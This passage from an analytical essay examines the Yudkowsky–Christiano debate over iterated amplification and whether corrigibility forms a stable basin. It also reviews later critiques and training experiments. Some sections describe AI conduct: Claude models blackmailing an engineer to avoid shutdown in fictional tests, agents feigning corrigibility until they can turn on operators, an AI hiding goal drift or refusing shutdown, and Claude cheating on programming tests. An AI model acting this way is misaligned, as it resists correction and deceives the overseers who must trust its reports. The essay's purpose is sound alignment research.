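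Whether each round shrinks or increases the error makes a large difference after many rounds. If each round removes a tenth of the error, about 1/38,000 of it is left after a hundred rounds, but if each round adds a tenth, the error grows almost 14,000-fold.

For readers who don't share the intuitions, Zhu compares corrigibility to two other traits. The first is extreme caution about being helpful. Someone who worries about how things could go wrong wants to learn of more ways they could and to get better at noticing them, which makes that person more cautious still. The second is caring deeply about the truth. People with this trait know they have biases and blind spots and look for ways to remove them, and both their beliefs and their skill at forming beliefs improve over time. A corrigible assistant would approach helping its operator in the same way. Since many people seem able to learn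 some version of the trait, Zhu thinks it is probably not too complicated for a powerful AI to learn.

One weakness of the comparison with truth-seekers is that an assistant can change what it studies, namely what its operator wants. Truth-seekers tend to agree in the end because they all study the same world, which doesn't change to suit their theories. A commenter in a related discussion raised this problem by asking which version of the operator the AI defers to. If it defers to the operator as they are now, it can move the basin by persuading them of something. If it defers to the operator as they were at the start, nothing pushes it back once it has talked them into a mistake.

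Zhu presents the intuitions cautiously. When the sceptic complains that corrigibility "still seems really fishy", Zhu answers that Christiano considers understanding it better one of his most important research directions. Christiano accepts that an AI might not be able to learn corrigibility safely, or that corrigibility might not be robust, and in either case he would feel "way more pessimistic" about the whole agenda. Zhu's list of open problems includes finding a formal definition, proving that the basin exists, and proving that machine-learning systems above some low threshold will land in it and stay there.

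### Why Yudkowsky thinks deference is anti-natural

In July 2018, in the long comment under the FAQ, Yudkowsky named two critical points on which he seemed to disagree with Christiano. One was whether willingness to be corrected is easy to learn, and the other was the "weird squiggles" that he expects ordinary training to produce. Before arguing at length, he wanted to know whether Christiano endorsed the FAQ, but he still gave his reasons in some detail.

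He grants part of the first intuition, agreeing that corrigibility probably has a core and that this core is probably simpler than the whole of human values. But he argues that a simple thing can be hard to learn. His example is a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, though it is 3 times 17. He thinks there is a fairly simple description of a mind that holds this one false belief, acts on it even at a loss, never unlearns it, and is otherwise fully competent. To train such a mind, people would have to label examples with what they thought would follow if 51 were prime, and everything else the mind learned about arithmetic would conflict with those labels.

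Yudkowsky calls traits like willingness to be corrected "anti-natural", as distinct from merely arbitrary. Developers have to supply an arbitrary goal, because an AI can't discover from its surroundings which goal they want it to have, but once the AI has the goal, thinking competently doesn't lead the AI away from it. He argues that almost any detailed way of thinking does lead an agent away from deference, because an agent that wants anything and understands its situation well enough will see that deferring sometimes gets it less of what it wants. His secondary reason is that rules of behaviour that don't reduce to a utility function (a single score for how good each outcome is) are hard to maintain as an agent grows more capable.

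Yudkowsky again compares training to natural selection, and thinks it is no coincidence that humans do not defer to the process that shaped them. He can imagine a person with an IQ of 100 who defers to aliens that eat babies. But he doubts the deference would last if that person became far more intelligent, understood exactly how the aliens worked and began to rewrite their own mind, even if they greatly respected the aliens and had trained hard in childhood to obey them. He thinks examples labelled by people would teach an AI the kind of deference found at an IQ of 100, and sees no reason to expect it to develop into the kind that would hold at an IQ of 1,000.

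The example of 51 may make deference look more fragile than it is. A later commenter in the thread objected that believing 51 is prime is a factual mistake, which learning arithmetic exposes, whereas wanting to defer to someone is not. The commenter asked what further learning would do to a person who wants everyone to have more resources and to use them as they like. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Adults with settled values would refuse to defer to a strange alien, but it doesn't follow that people whose whole upbringing had shaped them to defer would refuse too.

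However, Yudkowsky's argument requires only that deference conflicts with something else the AI wants and that the AI is intelligent enough to notice, not that deference is false. An AI that does useful work will have other aims, at least while it is doing the work.

### Christiano separates three questions

Christiano thought they were talking about different things, and he listed three questions about corrigibility:

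1. Can developers combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimization?
2. How much bigger does a model have to be if it must behave corrigibly on *all* inputs as well as do its task well?
3. If developers train a model to be corrigible in one situation, how likely is it to stay corrigible in a new one?

He thought Yudkowsky was mostly answering the third question, and wrote that he didn't care about it. He later called that wording much too strong, and said he meant only that his agenda does not rely on this kind of generalization. He considered the first question tricky and could see why someone might think it contained the whole problem. He guessed that it accounted for half of the disagreement, and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could ever give a guarantee about a model's worst behaviour.

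Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which won the contest prize, had already raised a serious objection on the first question. The post describes a dilemma about how finely amplification should divide a task. If the pieces are very small, no single helper can be tricked or corrupted by the piece it sees, but no helper sees the context either. The resulting AI would take its operator very literally and lack common sense, so it might fail to be corrigible even without bad intent. It could learn common sense by watching how people deal with one another, but some large pieces of that experience could corrupt it, and small ones would leave it too literal again.

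Christiano's distinction between the second and third questions clarifies his plan but doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument. Developers can't run a model on every input, so to know that it always behaves corrigibly, they must rely on the overseer and the worst-case techniques that Christiano was still developing. If deference is anti-natural, the second question may also have a discouraging answer, because a model that is both very capable and always deferential might have to be much larger or be very hard to find. A participant in the thread made this point and compared the difficulty to training a model that believes 51 is prime and still does its work well.

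The same participant, who had also described the agent that hides 1% of its thinking, doubted that there is a broad basin of true corrigibility. They suggested that the broad basin might instead be one of *seeming* corrigible until the agent gets a chance to turn on its operators. Truly corrigible agents and those that only seem so would both ask questions, accept corrections and offer to improve.

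Christiano replied that an agent waiting for its chance is not in the basin. If the basin is broad, an agent can't slide out of it by getting slightly worse at each round. It can leave only through some distinct event, and developers then have to find out whether their worst-case techniques can prevent that event. His claim is more modest than a reader would take from Zhu's two comparisons. It answers the worry that errors build up gradually over a hundred layers of delegation, but not the worry about an agent that was never corrigible.

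The participant also asked whether anyone could train for corrigibility without first understanding what an agent is. Alignment with a very weak-willed person, for example, is hard to define because the person's actions and wishes conflict. If corrigibility depends on the idea of agency, Christiano's project might have to wait for the kind of mathematical theory that MIRI worked on. Christiano didn't think so. He wrote that someone building an object for the wind to push needs to know enough about wind to design a sail, but doesn't need a complete definition of wind.

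Zhu's chapter on corrigibility clarified the disagreement with Yudkowsky more than anything else the three explainers wrote about the scheme. Zhu identified a premise that the memo had not addressed, described it as a pair of intuitions, and said that the agenda was in serious trouble without them. Yudkowsky could then say which part he accepted and which he rejected, and Christiano replied with which half of the problem he would be happy to find they disagreed about. The FAQ itself doesn't include this exchange, so a reader who stops before the comments will learn that the intuitions are uncertain but not why anyone thinks they are wrong.

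### One word for two things

Yudkowsky introduced the concept to AI safety. His original idea was to design an AI that "somehow understands that it may be flawed". It would let its designers fix it, avoid extreme actions, and keep doing both however much it learned. The designers would have to get this one property right on the first attempt, and could then correct their other mistakes as they found them. The property therefore has to keep working even when something else in the AI, including its goals, has gone wrong.

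In his essay on corrigibility, Christiano uses the word in the broadest possible sense, though he acknowledges that people often used it for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. A corrigible AI in this sense helps its operators avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify their preferences, keep control of their resources and make sure that their AI systems keep doing all this. He expects an AI that acts on its operator's approval to be corrigible if the operator wants it to be. He thinks corrigibility follows from a certain kind of helpfulness and needs no separate mechanism.

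In April 2018, before the memo came out, Shah's newsletter summarised a post by Stuart Armstrong that Shah thought misunderstood Christiano's version of corrigibility. In the post, a billionaire asks an AI how to choose between charities. Depending on the answer, the billionaire might come to care most about cost-effectiveness, low administrative costs or animals, all of which are compatible with what the billionaire values now. Armstrong concluded that the AI can't be corrigible here without first working out what the billionaire really values, which is the hard problem that corrigibility was supposed to avoid. As Shah understood it, Christiano's version is also about the AI's motivation, whatever outcome follows.

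That reading fits Christiano's remarks about manipulation. He would say no if asked whether he wanted his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, so an AI that cares about what he wants would not try, however pleasant the conversation. This argument addresses an AI that sets out to persuade, but it helps less with Armstrong's billionaire, whose values will shift with any honest answer.

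In a later discussion, Shah said he still thought Christiano and Yudkowsky had "pretty different things in mind". He argued that the broader version appears even in ordinary goal-directed systems. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is. Since the person has information the AI needs, the AI asks questions and accepts many kinds of correction. Shah took this as some evidence that corrigible behaviour is not so unnatural.

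The other participant answered that such an AI only learns facts and never lets anyone change its goal. Once it believes it knows the person's interests better than the person does, the participant argued, it will refuse to shut down and tell the person that they will understand later. If its goal has drifted, it will hide the drift. Shah replied that a less intelligent party can still have information that a more intelligent one lacks. For example, a parent who is accidentally hurting a child stops when the child cries, though the parent is far more capable. The participant replied that parents also overrule their children when they think they know better. Shah did find it plausible that accepting *shutdown* is especially anti-natural, and observed that most discussion of Christiano's version hardly mentions shutdown.

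Christiano and Yudkowsky mean partly different things by corrigibility, and each has the stronger argument about his own version. An AI that knows it has much to learn from its operator has good reason to welcome correction, but one that is confident and wrong does not, and Yudkowsky's version is meant for that case. Christiano's scheme would need that version too if an early model became sure of something false about its operator. The two would probably still disagree if they used clearer terms. Shah himself allowed that they might define corrigibility the same way and disagree about how hard it is to achieve. Christiano wrote in 2022 that honestly telling people what is going on seemed close to the core of corrigibility, and guessed that Yudkowsky tied the idea more closely to agency itself.

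### Does the basin run out?

Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the basin describes ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a fault, understand it and fix it. A corrigible AI lets them keep doing this. Gillen expects the process to remove every fault that shows up in tests and then stall, leaving the most important faults in place.

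The analogy is with a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, and must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can easily find leaks and drag on the lake, but it is hard to work out what salt, rust and large waves will do, and fixing only the faults seen on the lake will not make the ship ready for the storm. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away bad behaviour they see before then, but they often can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the test.

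Gillen gives two human examples of faults that would survive the lake and would not be visible while a person is young. Someone might behave well by imagining the approval of a mentor. If the imagined mentor never becomes more sophisticated, the person will eventually win every argument with them. If the person consults the mentor only when the mentor would know more, the person will eventually stop asking.

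A commenter asked why the AI could not notice such changes as they began and report them, as Christiano's argument predicts it would. Gillen conceded that some changes might be gradual enough for this, such as the AI's growing sense that it knows more than its overseer, but expected most to be sudden. Gillen argued that people usually stop endorsing a habit as soon as they see that it works against them. The commenter replied that people can take years to change a habit, and that believers often lose their faith in stages, which gives a pastor time to intervene. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy and that the pastor sometimes succeeds.

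Another commenter argued that the AI would do more of the correcting itself as it became more capable, and that a good reasoner never becomes too certain for strong new evidence to change its mind. Gillen answered that almost-aligned AIs may well correct some errors, but not those they would still endorse on reflection. This seems right, and it is close to Yudkowsky's point about confident AIs. But Gillen's conclusion that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail" is a much stronger claim, and it rests on Gillen's own attempts to imagine designs that pass every test and go wrong later. Gillen acknowledges that someone who looks for such designs may overestimate how likely they are.

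The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in late 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, is more hopeful because he thinks corrigibility can tolerate a good deal of error. He proposes that a corrigible AI should judge each action by whether it follows instructions, rather than try to maximise obedience in the world. Someone honest in this way refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. An AI that judges its actions like this lacks a reason to resist shutdown that one maximising its obedience over time would have, since an AI can't obey anyone once it is off.

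Yudkowsky considers this sort of rule hard to scale because no single fixed utility function describes it well. Carlsmith doubts that the mathematical arguments for such functions are very informative about real systems, and thinks the disadvantage of departing from them may be too small to matter.

Carlsmith illustrates the tolerance of error with two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a case where that would be catastrophic. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise most cats without sharing the human concept exactly, but a system told to produce the most cat-like image possible would expose every difference. Carlsmith thinks a rule against seizing power is more like the classifier, because the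 AI uses it to reject options and doesn't try to maximise anything about it.

Carlsmith still takes seriously the objection that corrigibility is anti-natural. Some AIs will have to pursue long-term results, and this conflicts with any rule that limits how they do it. If the rule forbids lying, the AI may find a way to take power without technically lying. If the rule has too little weight, a big enough gain outweighs it, and if it has too much, the AI becomes too timid to be useful. The researcher Max Harms wants to remove this conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only objective, with no moral values or other goals, as he explained in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Gillen thinks some tension remains in that plan, because the AI would have a strong incentive to let its human partner make certain mistakes.

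### How far trained dispositions carry over

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2018 with almost no evidence from trained models. Some now exists, and it shows that the kind of example matters a great deal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it took the bad option across three such tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

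| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines the bad option in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about the same as the row above |

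Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour had little effect. Examples that also gave reasons worked far better. Those in which the AI gave advice, and faced no dilemma of its own, did as well as the largest set with one twenty-eighth of the material. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas close to the test raised the test score without a matching improvement on the audit, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

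The success of the advice examples supports Christiano's hope that an AI can learn a general disposition from a modest amount of data. The failure of the obvious method matches what Gillen predicts will happen when developers train away the behaviour they can see. Neither result is direct evidence about Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns minds far more intelligent than their trainers.

Training on documents has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar method. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave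 worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

The basin claim is more specifically about whether an imperfect AI will help make a better one. One step in the work on Claude comes close to testing it. To make the advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft answers and then rewrite them to fit the constitution more closely. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests, but training on its rewritten answers brought the rate down to about 1%. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. A flawed model had improved its successor, much as Christiano expected, but it did so for one round, at the researchers' request and with a written standard to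 follow. The researchers also chose Sonnet 4 because the stronger Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour.

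## The objection to the scheme as a whole

Christiano had an answer, or at least a research plan, for each of the objections so far. Yudkowsky expected such replies, and says near the start of the memo that they tend to settle part of an objection but make some other difficulty worse. His main claim is therefore that he sees no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" with which the whole scheme works, and he calls the difficulties severe.

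### Choices that pull against each other

The variables are choices that a general description of iterated amplification leaves open, such as how clever the copied people are, how long each copy works and how closely it has to match the person. Yudkowsky discusses at least six trade-offs among these variables but never lists the trade-offs together.

| Choice | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
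|---|---|---|
| Let each person work for a month instead of a day | Workers can learn and understand more | Each training example takes 30 times as much human work |
| Copy people exactly | The copy is as good as the person | Only a superintelligence could do the copying |
| Copy people loosely | A weaker AI can do the copying | Likeness no longer guarantees good behaviour |
| Copy less clever people | The copier needs less ability | The group may never reach difficult ideas, or may reach them without understanding them |
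| Isolate the copier | A dangerous AI has fewer ways to act | It cannot ask questions, so it probably needs more examples |
| Train many copiers and compare them | No single copier has to be trustworthy | The project costs far more than a rival's |

The first choice has a large effect on the total amount of human work. The 14 million checks in Yudkowsky's calculation about dishonest predictors would take about 38,000 years of human work if each took a day, and more than a million years if each took a month.

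None of the explainers mentions confinement. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent system that copies humans would have to be confined so strictly that no signal gets out and nobody looks at its code. The developers could not let it choose which human behaviour to see next, presumably because its choices would give it a way to influence people. A learner that chooses its own examples can often manage with fewer, so confinement makes the shortage of human data worse.

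One of Christiano's own replies follows the same pattern. He says his copies can make mistakes "all over the place" without becoming misaligned. He adds that they might then not be competent, but he treats this as another problem for amplification to handle. Yudkowsky, however, also doubted whether amplification could turn weak agents into a capable group. Allowing less exact copies therefore helps answer Yudkowsky's objection about imitation but makes his objection about groups harder to answer.

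### Four conditions at once

Towards the end of the memo, Yudkowsky lists what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. He again uses D for the amount of imperfection in the copies.

1. Before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world, developers can build AIs able to make copies with imperfection D, and equally imperfect copies of groups of those copies.
2. Both kinds of copy keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
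3. Groups of copies are capable enough for a "pivotal act", a task decisive enough to remove the danger from other AIs, and the members' good intentions govern how the group does it.
4. Developers can either trust one AI to do the copying or get faithful copies from many untrusted ones, without needing too many human examples or too much computing power.

All four conditions have to hold for the same D. Suppose D runs from 0 for an exact copy to 10 for a useless one, goodness survives only up to a D of 2, and the AIs available in time can do no better than 4. Each of the first two conditions then holds for some values of D, but no value satisfies both. Someone who checked them separately would correctly conclude that developers could meet either one on its own.

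The usual way of combining uncertain steps is to multiply their probabilities, which assumes the steps are independent. If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, this would give a 24% chance that all four hold. But when meeting one condition makes another harder to meet, the joint chance can be much lower, even zero.

The fourth condition offers two routes, and Yudkowsky objected to both. If developers could trust one very powerful AI to copy people faithfully, he asked why they would not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they relied on many untrusted AIs, they might need millions of trustworthy people, and he did not believe any existing government could run such a project well. He worried that this second route would make a technical disagreement look political, and he asked to settle the technical points first. Christiano agreed that the disagreement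 was almost entirely technical, and needing a million people would not have ruled the scheme out for him.

Yudkowsky expects that developers pursuing the scheme will never start if they wait for enough computing power and human examples, will fail if they use weak AIs to imitate people, and will be killed by a superintelligence if they use one. He concludes that the scheme cannot produce an aligned powerful AI unless its developers already have an aligned superintelligence. He rejects the milder verdict that the scheme needs some further insights to work in practice, although he admits that nobody knows what further insights may bring.

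The verdict depends mostly on the second of these outcomes, because Christiano plans to start with a weak AI and strengthen it over repeated rounds. If a weak first assistant can be safe, and groups of assistants can gain ability without gaining harmful aims, the scheme doesn't need to start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects failure here because of his earlier doubts about groups and training, so the verdict is no more certain than they are.

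Even so, his demand for consistency is reasonable. To meet it, Christiano would have to describe one version of the scheme, with a stated working time, quality of copy, number of examples and cost, and show that this version survives every objection. He does not do that in his replies. Several of his answers also depend on one another. Informed oversight needs a smarter overseer, amplification produces that overseer, and amplification in turn needs helpers that earlier oversight has found safe. This need not be circular, since each round relies on the one before, but it makes the scheme depend heavily on the first round.

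Christiano accepts all the difficulties as legitimate and largely agrees with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with his account of Christiano's current beliefs. He has the impression that Yudkowsky thinks resolving the difficulties is about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and says he doesn't clearly understand why. He argues that nobody claims to have finished, and that the question is which directions are most promising. Yudkowsky partly accepts this standard himself. He can't name any MIRI paper that would succeed in aligning an AGI, and he would find it odd to expect a workable scheme from anyone yet.

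### Issue 7 as a whole

Shah's summary of the memo is about 250 words long. He opens by calling the memo a list of challenges, then gives four numbered points, each followed by Christiano's response in brackets. Under "My opinion", he says the second and third points worry him most, and he ends by recommending the memo as a good explanation of common critiques.

This format is sensible for a newsletter that came out two days after the memo. Readers get both men's views, can match each reply to its objection, and can tell Shah's view from theirs. The individual points are accurate, apart from the omissions and small changes already described.

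But the form suits a list, and Yudkowsky's main claim was about how the items on his list affect one another. Shah keeps part of that claim in the third point, where he says that exact copying is too hard and that loose copying brings back the problems of reinforcement learning. He leaves out the other connections. The bracketed responses each answer one objection on its own, which is the kind of answer Yudkowsky complained about in his opening. Shah omits that complaint, so the objections look like four separate problems with four separate plans. For example, his reader learns that Christiano wants a strong overseer, but not that the overseer has to come from amplification, which the first two points call into question.

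Shah picked out the second and third objections as the most worrying and discussed a separate reason for hope about each, but he seems not to have fully realised how strongly they conflict. The second is about whether groups of limited agents can become capable enough, and the third is about how anyone could copy people well enough. Copying less able people makes the third problem easier to solve but the second harder.

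Shah also leaves out Yudkowsky's overall conclusion. In the memo, Christiano has the last word, but only after Yudkowsky has stated that conclusion. In issue 7, each point ends with Christiano's reply and the entry ends with Shah's opinion, so readers never learn what Yudkowsky thought his points added up to. The entry also omits Christiano's general admission that the difficulties were legitimate, which would have helped Yudkowsky's case. Shah could have said in one sentence that Yudkowsky thinks no single version of the scheme escapes all four problems, because fixing one makes another worse.

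### An unnamed sceptic

Zhu had more room in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which has nearly thirty questions, many of them objections from an unnamed sceptic. Its only pointer to the memo is a link labelled "Eliezer's thoughts" in a list of good earlier discussions. Zhu doesn't describe those thoughts or mention the memo's conclusion that the scheme fundamentally doesn't work.

On corrigibility, the sceptic asks four questions in a row, each time rejecting the previous answer. But when the subject changes, the sceptic drops the old worry and never objects that an answer in one chapter undermines an answer in another. For instance, the sceptic doesn't notice that the ant colony conflicts with Zhu's reassurance about groups of aligned agents.

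A similar tension affects Zhu's starting point, which is also the FAQ's best reply to the claim that the scheme needs an aligned superintelligence. Zhu would begin with a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia, something like a much better Wolfram|Alpha. The developers would restrict it, perhaps by limiting how long it can reflect, so that it couldn't do anything dangerous without its overseer recognising the danger. Several questions later, Zhu says that this first assistant must also be above the threshold past which enough reflection leads to any insight.

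The two requirements don't contradict each other, because one is about what the assistant can do in a short time and the other is about what it could do without a time limit. Zhu's scheme needs a system that is above the threshold while its restrictions keep it safe. That would be a consistent setting of two of Yudkowsky's variables, and Zhu could have defended it that way. But Zhu gives the two requirements as answers to different questions, and nobody asks whether one system can meet both. A strict limit on reflection also brings back the problem of what people can achieve in a day.

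When the sceptic doubts that corrigibility and training against catastrophe will be enough, Zhu replies that this is "more a capabilities question" than an alignment question. Zhu is right by Christiano's definition, under which an AI that tries hard to avoid a disaster and fails is still aligned. But Yudkowsky's conditions require the same system to be both good and capable, so calling the difficulty a capabilities question doesn't remove it as a difficulty for the scheme.

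Asked how close the agenda is to completion, Zhu answers "Not very close" and concedes that the open problems might be extraordinarily difficult. Zhu also warns readers not to mistake Christiano's optimism for a belief that he has a solution. These answers still amount to saying that the scheme needs further insights, a judgment Yudkowsky considered and rejected. A reader of the FAQ would learn about the hard problems but not that a leading critic thought solving them one at a time might not help.

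### Softening in the other direction

The explainers also toned down what Christiano thought of MIRI's research. In the memo, he argues that the hardest problems in his approach, such as hidden purposes and harmful optimization inside a trained system, would also affect any other approach. He doubts that MIRI's work on decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts and how an AI could trust its successors would make those problems much easier. To him, it looks like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He expects it to help a little, but thinks it could help much more only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he thinks would be a very serious handicap.

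In the FAQ, the two programmes seem more complementary. Zhu says that worst-case guarantees and a formal account of corrigibility might each require substantial progress on "MIRI-style research". In Zhu's hopeful scenario, two countries in an arms race build AIs according to Christiano's agenda. The AIs help them negotiate a treaty, and in the peace that follows, people solve the problems on MIRI's agenda "in earnest" and build a provably safe, self-improving AI.

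Zhu had grounds for this. Christiano endorsed the FAQ, and he told Yudkowsky that he would rather work through philosophical questions as part of a concrete strategy than in the abstract. That approach could include some of MIRI's topics. But readers couldn't tell from the FAQ that Christiano thought MIRI was working on the wrong things. Shah also leaves this criticism out of issue 7.

Shah also omits Yudkowsky's praise. Yudkowsky says in the memo that he is still excited by Christiano's thinking and that the idea of trustworthy imitation may one day prove vital. He considers any thought that squarely attacks even one alignment difficulty a large and unusual accomplishment. He recommends giving Christiano as much money as Christiano says he can use, and wishes he could use more. Issue 7 therefore makes Yudkowsky seem less opposed to the scheme, and less admiring of Christiano, than he was.

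### Accounts with a larger argument

Christiano himself gave a short account of MIRI's overall objection a year later, in AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He says that MIRI would ask why an amplified agent should be aligned at all, and would say that his proposal has only moved the core difficulty around. This account is closer to the memo's main claim than anything in the three explainers, though it leaves out the particular choices that conflict. Christiano doesn't accept that there is such a core difficulty, and he wants more support for MIRI's "deep reasons" than he has seen. He also says that MIRI had conceded a lot on this part of the problem in the previous four years, which MIRI might dispute.

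Christiano illustrates the disagreement with animal breeding. He thinks he might well succeed in breeding a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than humans. As he understands MIRI's answer, the animal would not stay friendly if its intelligence or situation changed radically. Christiano thinks it doesn't need to, because the first animal only has to help him breed a slightly smarter one that is also friendly. MIRI seems to expect the process to go a little further wrong with each generation, while Christiano finds it plausible that each generation will be better than the last at keeping it on track.

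The interview also suggests why pointing out that the scheme needs several conditions to hold at once had less effect on Christiano than Yudkowsky might have hoped. Christiano counts several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a chance to escape harm. The problem may not be real, people may cope with it as it comes up, researchers may solve it on paper in advance, or developers may refuse to build an AI that would destroy what they value. If there were four independent saving throws, each with an even chance, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time, whereas a scheme that needed four such conditions to hold together would succeed about 6% of the time. Christiano's saving throws are reasons for optimism about the future in general, though, and most of them could succeed even if iterated amplification failed.

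Christiano told AI Impacts that most people find MIRI's view "kind of incomprehensible" because it rests on a complicated cluster of intuitions. Jessica Taylor had tried to explain those intuitions well before the memo. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Taylor's account of the motivation for MIRI's research, which followed up on a post about why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different directions. Zhu links to the memo and to two pieces by Taylor.

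The earlier post lists eighteen intuitions, of which four are shared, six underlie MIRI's approach and eight underlie Christiano's. Taylor confirmed with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, that the six resembled some of his main reasons. None of the three explainers is known to have checked with MIRI in this way. One of the six is that researchers who don't work out how a kind of thinking operates will put their confusion in a box and hide the real problem. In amplification, the box could be a trained network or a group of people in which nobody sees the whole. This is much the same complaint as the one about pushing the difficulty around, and it gives a reason why local answers might not solve the whole problem.

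The follow-up post sets out a chain of reasoning:

1. The first AIs capable of a pivotal act will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, this reasoning will not happen in the part of the system that its designers understand.
3. It will therefore happen in a learned part that they don't understand.
4. That part will come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
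5. The result will be a catastrophe.

AlphaGo's designers, for example, understood its tree search but not whatever reasoning its network had learned. Taylor describes Christiano's programme as an attempt to align a system whose important reasoning is in the learned part. The chain also helps to explain Yudkowsky's verdict, because if any AI able to copy people well must already contain a powerful reasoner with its own goal, the danger is present before the first round of amplification.

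Issawiki's *MIRI vs Paul research agenda hypotheses*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, breaks this chain into four premises and says that Christiano disputes the one about random goals. The page therefore preserves an argument for MIRI's position whose steps depend on one another. But for Yudkowsky's objections to iterated amplification, Rice uses Shah's summary. Rice matches its four points to three of Christiano's hopes: that a smarter overseer's judgment is a safe training goal, that occasional feedback is enough, and that a team of aligned agents can be smarter than its members and still aligned. The first two points are objections to the hope about teams, and the fourth seems to be an objection to the one about occasional feedback. The third may not apply to any of these hopes, because Christiano isn't aiming for exact imitation.

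Rice concludes that each objection can mostly be seen as an attack on one of the hopes. That is a reasonable conclusion from four separate points, but the memo's main claim doesn't fit the pattern, because it is about whether all the hopes can be true of one system. Rice's page shows how Shah's compression carried over into a later account by a careful reader.

### Using AI to align AI

Yudkowsky and Soares now regard their own past alignment research as a failure, and MIRI's public position is much broader than an objection to one scheme. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

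Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an objection of the same form as the 2018 verdict, this time to the plan of having AIs solve the alignment problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes their argument that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the problem and, if honest, would say so. An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, they argue, and nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. The developers again need the thing they are trying to make, here because alignment research takes a superintelligence. The reason in the memo was that copying people exactly takes one.

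The book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, adds that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Developers could reject an AI's flawed plans until it produced one so complicated that they could no longer find any flaws it might still have. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field has already failed to tell good plans from bad ones, even when everyone involved was human, nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and people had years to think.

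This second argument has support outside MIRI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe the gradual automation of alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. They argue that it could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, because much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate, is one of the paper's four authors. Their warning doesn't depend on a hostile superintelligence, and they don't claim that the plan must fail.

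*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, by the critic joshc, answers the book much as Christiano answered MIRI with his breeding example. An AI that developers can trust with year-long research tasks could build one they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Ten doublings would lead from one-year tasks to tasks of about a thousand years, and no AI in the series would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. For a weaker AI to train a stronger one, joshc suggests having many one-year agents score the work of a single two-year agent, a method close to amplification. The one-year agents could also test the two-year agent on old forecasting questions whose answers they know and it doesn't.

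One commenter objected that the first step already assumes a solution to alignment. Another pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks lasting an hour. This commenter argued that people can check whether an AI has altered the tests for a program, but that it is much less clear how they would check its opinion on whether a change makes its successor more obedient or better at escaping oversight. Joshc conceded that someone has to align one AI at some point, but replied that it need not be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate. Christiano needs the same of his first assistant. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would still not be clever enough to solve alignment, but joshc asks it only to align the next AI in the series.

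## How the two sides and later readers responded

Christiano saw drafts of the FAQ, and his corrections did a lot to make it a reliable account of his views. If Yudkowsky had seen drafts of the FAQ and issue 7, he would probably have noticed that his main claim was missing from both.

### Who checked the explanations

After publishing the FAQ, Zhu added a note near the top saying that Christiano has no major disagreements with anything in it, would have put many small points differently, and endorses it as a reasonable representation of his views. The note also says that earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked Zhu to correct. Zhu needed these corrections despite admiring the agenda and having already discussed it with Christiano many times.

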